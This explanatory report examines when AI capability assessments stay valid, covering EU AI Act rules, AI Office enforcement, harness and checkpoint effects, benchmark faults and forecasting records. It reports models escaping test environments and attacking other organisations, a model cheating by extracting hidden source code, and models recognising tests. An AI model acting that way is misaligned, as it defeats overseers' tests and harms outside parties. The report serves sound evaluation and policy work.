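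American medical device regulation shows why, when a product fails, the products cleared by comparison with it need attention. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, including some devices sold before the modern rules began in 1976. Two 2023 studies in *JAMA* linked recalled predecessors to a higher risk of recall for the new device. Kadakia and colleagues started with devices that had faced the most serious class of recall and traced the earlier devices used to justify them, while Everhart and colleagues followed a much larger group of cleared devices to see which ones manufacturers later recalled. The new devices did not necessarily inherit the fault, since some types of device are riskier than others and fail more often in every generation. The comparison with AI is looser still,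 because a recall follows a problem that someone has noticed, while a dangerous capability that an assessment missed may cause no visible problem until somebody uses it.

### Saying in advance what would change the decision

The Code is also meant to keep developers from relying on an assessment once the reasons behind it no longer apply. Under Measure 7.2, the developer's report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

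A developer might argue that its model could not help a novice make a biological weapon because it scored well below experts on laboratory protocols. The developer could then write that this argument would fail if better prompting raised the model's score to the experts' level. Later readers would know which result to look for, and the developer would find it harder to decide afterwards that the result had never mattered.

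How useful these conditions are depends on how specific they are. The Code does not require them to be measurable, so a developer could write that its argument would fail "if new evidence showed a significant increase in risk". This condition applies to almost any safety argument and would not help anyone recognise when it had been met.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must revise its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model's abilities or use, and a serious incident. Better test methods can also be grounds for an update if they suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong. If the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the change on the market. In other cases, it must finish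 within a "reasonable amount of time".

For its most capable models, the developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and available tools have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk. These exceptions apply only to the schedule, so a developer that learns of a serious flaw in its assessment must still update the report.

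The exception for an upcoming release seems reasonable given the developer's workload. But once the new model is out, the old one may no longer be among the company's most capable, so the six-month schedule may not apply to it again, even if many people still use it. Updates would then depend on the developer noticing that something has gone wrong.

The developer must base an update on a full assessment, though it can keep the parts of the old document that are still appropriate. It must also add a log of what changed and why, which lets the AI Office follow a judgement from one version to the next. The safety margin must account for possible weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a developer with a record of underestimating its models should leave more room for error.

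### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though so far it has mostly asked questions. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective steps and issue fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is probably wrong because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

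Borak reports that more than 30 companies received requests from the Commission. Mondaq's account links the 30 companies to requests about copyright and training data, which suggests that the figure is a poor measure of safety enforcement. A separate set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

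The questions about outside evaluation could test the reference-model rule. A developer that used no outside evaluators for a model may have to say whether it relied on the exemption, and the Office could then ask for the comparison used to justify it. But none of these accounts mentions a question about reference models.

The Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, reports Virkkunen saying that they went out the previous Friday, so there may have been two rounds. She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture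 and had learned of some cases from the press.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. This question is the most relevant to reuse because, if an incident undermines the assessment of one model, the developer should also reconsider any model it cleared by comparison with that one.

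The law's requirements for models still in testing are less clear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as raising this question. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before the Act required a full assessment, and the Act would apply earlier only if containment failed. However, signatories of the Code must run lighter tests throughout development.

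Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as late as January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Office may also lack the staff to check many comparisons in detail. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. Their objection applies strongly to the reference-model rule, because the developer chooses the reference,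 runs the benchmarks and decides which gains are minor.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 gives developers more discretion over when to reuse an earlier assessment. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law has no rule on when an earlier model's assessment may replace a new one, and no equivalent of the EU's reference model.

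The law also leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. A developer could choose a strict test, such as any material gain on a dangerous task, or a loose one that covers only major new training runs. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a loose test that the developer describes accurately and follows would be harder to challenge.

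New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so the act leaves much the same question open. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, and an auditor with access to the test results could check whether a particular release counted as a substantial modification. A developer's published framework shows how it defines that term, but not whether the release met the definition.

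## Why an assessment can stop being valid after release

State laws require a report when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model, but an assessment can go out of date even if the model does not change. Users may run the model in better software, and the developer may later discover that the test was faulty or that its own testers did not try hard enough.

### The software around the model

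A model works inside supporting software, often called a harness, which passes it information, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. The harness can greatly affect test results. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the two scores to different harnesses. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories.

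The two headline scores came from different settings for reasoning effort as well. With the same setting in both harnesses, the results were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the first with maximum effort, and the second setup cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098.

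OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after OpenAI turned on the same two features. The benchmark's harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make the explanation credible.

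Comparisons between models can also mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own coverage, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still far higher than Sol's score.

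A long cyberattack, like the harmless tasks in ARC-AGI-3, requires a model to keep track of what it has already tried. A harness that discards that record could make a capable model look harmless. If the developer later adds memory to its product, or an attacker writes a better harness, the earlier failure is no longer good evidence of what the model can do.

Changing the software sometimes makes little difference. METR (2026) compared two testing platforms using time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% in METR's main figures). On METR's older tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes on one platform and 78 on the other. On a newer set of tasks, the two figures were 116 and 119 minutes. Only rerunning some of the old tests can show whether a change of software matters, and it makes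 sense to start with the long ones, where lost memory would affect the results most.

### A different checkpoint

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

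These runs alone do not establish that the model improved, although the later checkpoint succeeded six times and the earlier one three times. Of the 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among the twenty attempts, 62,120 give one checkpoint at least three more successes than the other. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a p-value of about 0.37, which means that if the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

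The results also don't show that the checkpoints were equally good. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a comparison with ten attempts each would find a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level only about one time in eight. A developer's report of "no significant change" after such a small test would therefore be weak evidence that performance had stayed the same.

Other evidence makes a real improvement likely. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the earlier one had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts the newer checkpoint about seven months ahead of the previous trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months). It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months) and the early checkpoint very close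 to GPT-5.5. The ranges overlap, so the size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction.

According to Epoch AI, the newer checkpoint is the one Anthropic gave on 7 April to the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. AISI's first results therefore seem to come from a weaker model than the one those companies were using. Some people concluded from early tests that Mythos Preview was about as capable as GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks they may have been right about the version they were discussing.

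This problem could arise with any model that a developer keeps training while outsiders test it. Testing the final checkpoint from scratch would delay the release, but the developer could at least repeat a sample of the hardest tests on it. Recording how far each attempt went would make a small number of runs more informative. On The Last Ones, the early checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, and a change in that average can be easier to detect than a change in the number of complete attacks.

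### Faulty tests and easy tests

In January 2026 METR revised the tasks behind its time horizons. It removed 15 of the original 170, changed 53 and added 73, which brought the total to 228. It removed or changed tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get a high score without doing the work.

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation. Most of the new estimates fall within the old margins of error, which were wide. If a developer had set a threshold at three hours, the same GPT-5 model would have been below it on the old estimate and above it on the new one.

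METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. If a reference model's test turns out to be faulty after the developer has retired the model, outsiders may be unable to repeat the measurement. The developer should therefore keep a copy of the model for as long as later decisions depend on it.

The revised tests still have weaknesses. METR had people complete only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take. If those estimates are too high, the time horizons of the best models will be too high as well.

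Faults in a benchmark can also make a model look further from the highest achievable score than it is. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, asks models to take control of a system by exploiting one of 898 known software flaws. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. If the true figure is 65%, a model that succeeds on half of all the problems has solved about 77% of the solvable ones. A developer who thought the maximum was 100% would greatly overestimate how much the score could still rise.

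Other tests become too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter cybersecurity problems on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). AISI says that without this limit, the success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

Cheating creates a different problem, because the testers have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon from the same runs:

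| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for a skill the task was not meant to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts removes several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval calculated without them extends to more than five years of full-time work. The ability to extract hidden code might itself worry someone assessing cybersecurity risk.

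METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the model's other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs sharply from it. Anyone who later cites "11.3 hours" as the model's measured ability omits the two other estimates and METR's reasons for its conclusion.

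### Weak elicitation

Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had left basic techniques out of some evaluations, including best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best one. It judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and began systematically tracking such gaps. That judgement could have been right even if the testing was poor, provided the models were far below the thresholds.

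Outside testing has improved since then. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and access to the model's raw reasoning. If outside testers underestimate a model now, limited time, computing power and access are the more likely reasons.

AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the simulated network attacks, and its performance was still improving at that limit. The limit on the shorter problems is 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of that. AISI deliberately keeps this lower limit, along with simple supporting software, so that it can compare models over time. The design is good for measuring a trend, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do, which makes it a poor way to rule out a dangerous capability.

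Outside testers often have little time to assess a model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that two of them, AISI and Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix problems and run the tests again. Most outside testers also lack access to the model's internals, which would let them use stronger methods. After release, users have months to find better prompts and write better software, so what people can get out of a model tends to increase even if the developer never updates it.

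A model may also recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, which doesn't prove that it held anything back. But if a model performs differently when it recognises a test, its failures are weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, and its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. Repeating the test would not help, because the model could recognise it every time, but a successful attack is still good evidence of ability.

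METR suggests that a future model with far fewer signs of misbehaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A test that finds little or no misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret without information about how the developer trained the model.

### What a clean result can support

Even with strong elicitation and a well-designed test, a complete lack of successes leaves room for a substantial success rate. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate:

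*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 attempts without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. After 100, it is about 3%, and it falls below 1% after 299 failures in a row. For larger numbers of attempts, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. After ChatGPT agent failed 16 times at the simulated network break-in, the bound was about 17%, so its later success in one of 30 attempts did not contradict the earlier result.

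Even a 3% success rate may be too high if an attacker can make many attempts. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an invented example from legal research in which a law firm reviews 200 memos and can trace every citation. The firm may still decide to approve the system, but Reynolds points out that it has not shown that the error rate is zero. By the formula above, the rate could be as high as 1.5%.

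The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Mythos Preview's first failures on Cooling Tower, a simulation AISI built around industrial control systems, show why this matters. The model got stuck in the sections that involved ordinary computer networks, so its failures provided little evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems. A hundred more attempts that got stuck in the same place would have added little to that evidence.

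Realistic tests make it hard to get a low upper bound on a model's success rate because each attempt can use so many tokens. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 attempts at The Last Ones could use nearly 30 billion. Developers can run short tests hundreds of times, but these give a precise result for a task that may have little to do with a real attack. Ruling out a capability requires both kinds of test, and the small number of realistic attempts will usually be the weakest part of the evidence.

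### Which parts survive a change

A developer rarely has to discard a whole assessment when something changes. Reynolds suggests recording five things about each result: the system tested, the kind of cases used, the test conditions, the outcome and the period the result covers. After an update, the developer then reexamines the conclusions that depend on what changed. Task definitions, reference answers and scoring methods can often carry over, but claims about what the model produces need new evidence if the model has changed materially.

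For Mythos Preview, AISI could use The Last Ones again and keep its estimate that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The success rate of 3 in 10 came from the earlier checkpoint, so it had to be measured again. A new harness also requires new results, even if the model is the same. If only the scoring was faulty, the developer may be able to rescore the old answers without running the model again.

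When the harness, checkpoint or token limit changes, readers can work out which earlier results are affected only if the report says what the testers used for each one. Details about individual attempts matter too. METR was able to calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it knew which attempts involved cheating. A reader who had only the final score could not have done this.

Keeping results for individual questions also helps a developer check whether an update changed anything. Reynolds describes a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores before and after. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but the scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average. Gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. A developer that sees the same average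 after an update could miss a large gain on the few questions that matter most for a dangerous task.

Reynolds thinks the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how much the developer or user knows about the change, and how broad a claim they want to make. A company that builds on someone else's model may have to approve a narrower use if it cannot find out what an update changed. These rules are sensible, but he demonstrates the procedure on made-up results, so his paper doesn't show that following it leads to better release decisions.

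When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it reused its conclusion from GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models spreading on their own. To check that this conclusion still applied, METR looked for risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to access and do, and found none. It also measured a new time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR therefore had evidence that the new model was an incremental improvement, which the earlier conclusion covered. If OpenAI had changed the training incentives in a way that affected the risks, the same time horizon would not have been enough to justify reusing the conclusion.

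## How accurate past estimates of AI capability have been

METR's conclusion about GPT-5 was partly a forecast, because it covered similar models that OpenAI had not built yet. Many capability assessments contain such forecasts. For example, a developer that relies on an assessment for six months assumes that nobody will find a much better way to use the model in that time. Knowing how earlier forecasts turned out helps readers decide how much to trust new ones.

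### Wrong forecasts and overconfident ones

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. About three in ten of the events she gives a 30% chance should happen, so when one does, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether she is well calibrated. She is overconfident if events she considers almost certain often fail to happen, or if events she almost rules out often happen.

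The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

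Suppose Ana and Ben each predict whether a new model will pass ten tests of dangerous abilities. Both expect it to fail every test, but Ana gives it a 30% chance of passing each one and Ben gives it 5%. The model passes three. For each of those three tests, Ana's squared error is 0.49 and Ben's is about 0.90. For each of the other seven, hers is 0.09 and his is 0.0025. The Brier score is the average of these errors, so lower is better. Ana's is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.27. Ben leaned the right way on seven of the ten tests, but he would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time. If the model had failed all ten tests, his score would have been 0.0025 and hers 0.09.

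A useful forecaster has to be well calibrated and also tell likely events from unlikely ones. Ana was well calibrated, but she gave every test the same chance, so she could not have told a developer which three to worry about.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best AI model in their sample at the time, scored 0.101 on questions about real events. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, did modestly better. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are mostly useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same ones.

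Developers rarely give probabilities with their findings. When Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of a threshold, it could have meant a 5% or a 40% chance of being wrong, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from that judgment. The best records come from outside forecasters, who mostly predicted test scores rather than whether a particular model was dangerous.

### Estimates that were too low

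In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with what happened on the first 38 questions to have known outcomes. Four of these concerned the performance of AI systems on particular tests, and the forecasters gave low probabilities to what the systems went on to achieve:

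| Result that AI systems achieved by mid-2025 | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both groups thought the wrong answer was more likely on all four questions, and the superforecasters scored worse because they were more certain.

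These four errors are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because if AI as a whole improved faster than the forecasters expected, they would have been wrong on all four. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

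The Forecasting Research Institute's later panels also underestimated AI progress. At the end of 2025, the institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

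The apparent error of about five years comes from a section with only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 14% corresponds to about two. The top four models before it had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to their combined total. The experts did underestimate progress, but on such a short test, a few extra solutions can look like years of progress.

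*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and only about 20 minutes below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

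The forecasters could have done better by extending the recent trend. AISI estimates that METR's 80% time horizon had been doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to roughly 6 hours by the end of December. The experts' answer implies a doubling time of about seven months, so they either expected a large slowdown or did not work out what the recent trend implied.

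But trends can change quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete had doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, so strictly it did not make a failed forecast. Still, anyone who planned around the November figure would have prepared for much slower progress than occurred. AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended heavily on any one model, and found that it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. That range describes how well the curve fits past models, and is much too narrow as an estimate of how far the next models might depart from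 the curve.

### Estimates that were too high

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. It is therefore fair to grade the scenario as roughly Kokotajlo's forecast, but not as the shared view of everyone who wrote it.

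The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the measurable quantities in the AI 2027 scenario moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

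The 65% figure depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Nearly half of them were about computing power, so the group averaged by category. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time horizon measure has two grades because the original graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104% of the pace the group's model implied when plotted correctly. Later in 2026 the group raised its overall grade to roughly 70–90%, after removing some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The group graded its own work, but it published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

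One of the scenario's errors was to overestimate how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. When the group lowered that estimate, its new figure for the end of the year was close to its original figure for the start.

A survey that ran around the beginning of 2025 is a better test of direction, because everyone answered the same questions about the same date. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting fast progress:

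| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
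| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Their large miss on Cybench matters most for a safety assessment. Epoch AI thinks some respondents assumed the test was hard and didn't extend the trend in past scores, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might alarm people. The second group was predicting what developers would publish, so they could be wrong even with a good idea of what models can do.

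OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is an older and better-known example of overestimation. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which could continue a passage of text in fairly fluent prose. At first it released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Two researchers from Brown University had already released their own full-sized copy in August, so OpenAI could not have kept the capability from the public for the whole nine months.

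When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that people considered its text fairly convincing, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had judged GPT-2's capabilities roughly correctly but worried too much about misuse, since no known wave of harm followed once anyone could download the model.

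OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Critics often cite the case as a false alarm, but OpenAI didn't state a probability of harm, so we can't tell whether it was overconfident or took a sensible precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

### Whether language models help novices make biological weapons

Researchers have returned to this question several times, usually by measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes an early experiment and was published in January 2024 by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well.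 Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

Later that month OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). For the study, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a set of written tasks, and randomly chose who could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making multiple comparisons. OpenAI acknowledged that the biologists' gain would have been significant if it had tested only for overall accuracy.

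The RAND and OpenAI studies were reasonable first attempts, but neither showed that models gave no help. RAND had few teams to compare, and OpenAI found gains among participants who used the model. Both studies also relied on written work and on models from 2023. Citing them later as evidence that "AI does not help with biological weapons" would treat inconclusive results about old models as ruling out help from new ones.

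In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND in 2025, Brent and McKelvey dispute an assumption behind earlier reassuring assessments. They question whether building a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people can gain only by doing the work. They point to people who succeeded at difficult technical projects without formal training, and argue that words can convey more of the necessary knowledge than earlier assessments allowed. They also report that three models from 2024 could give useful guidance on difficult laboratory work.

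Their argument weakens any assessment that rules out a capability solely because it requires tacit knowledge. But they did not test whether novices in a laboratory could carry out a model's instructions, and even sound instructions may still be of little use to a novice who cannot follow them.

Forecasters also underestimated how well models would do on written tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about one critical AI capability threshold, which concerned a written virology test. Most of the experts did not expect models to reach it until 2030, although models had already done so in early 2025. Underestimating how well models would answer difficult questions is not the same as misjudging how many people could make a weapon.

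In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to High in 2025. OpenAI did, and Epoch AI takes this to mean that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. That reading is too strong for the summer of 2025, because OpenAI applied the High label to ChatGPT agent and then to GPT-5 as a precaution. Respondents underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the level, but it is less clear whether they also underestimated what the models could do.

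The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025. The participants then attempted real laboratory tasks that modelled parts of the relevant work. In the group with models, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

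Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal. By a standard calculation from these counts, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates is about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by almost four-fifths or nearly tripling it. If models had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

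In the secondary results, however, participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect on novices who had to do the whole job, but it does not rule out a modest effect, which could still matter if many people tried.

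Studies of written work have found larger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one dangerous procedure as those with only the internet. The finding comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and AISI checked in a laboratory that the plans were feasible. That effect is well outside the interval that the trial by Hong and colleagues found for completing the whole job. Both results can be right if models are much better at supplying a plan than at making up for a novice's lack of skill.

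AISI reports that novices with access to models have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. Without a comparison group, such successes do not show how much the models helped.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models by October 2026. A developer that relies on Hong and colleagues to clear a current model is therefore using the 2025 models as reference models, and has to explain why newer models would not help more. The study's careful design does not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from what has changed since the study.

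### How much faster developers think AI makes them

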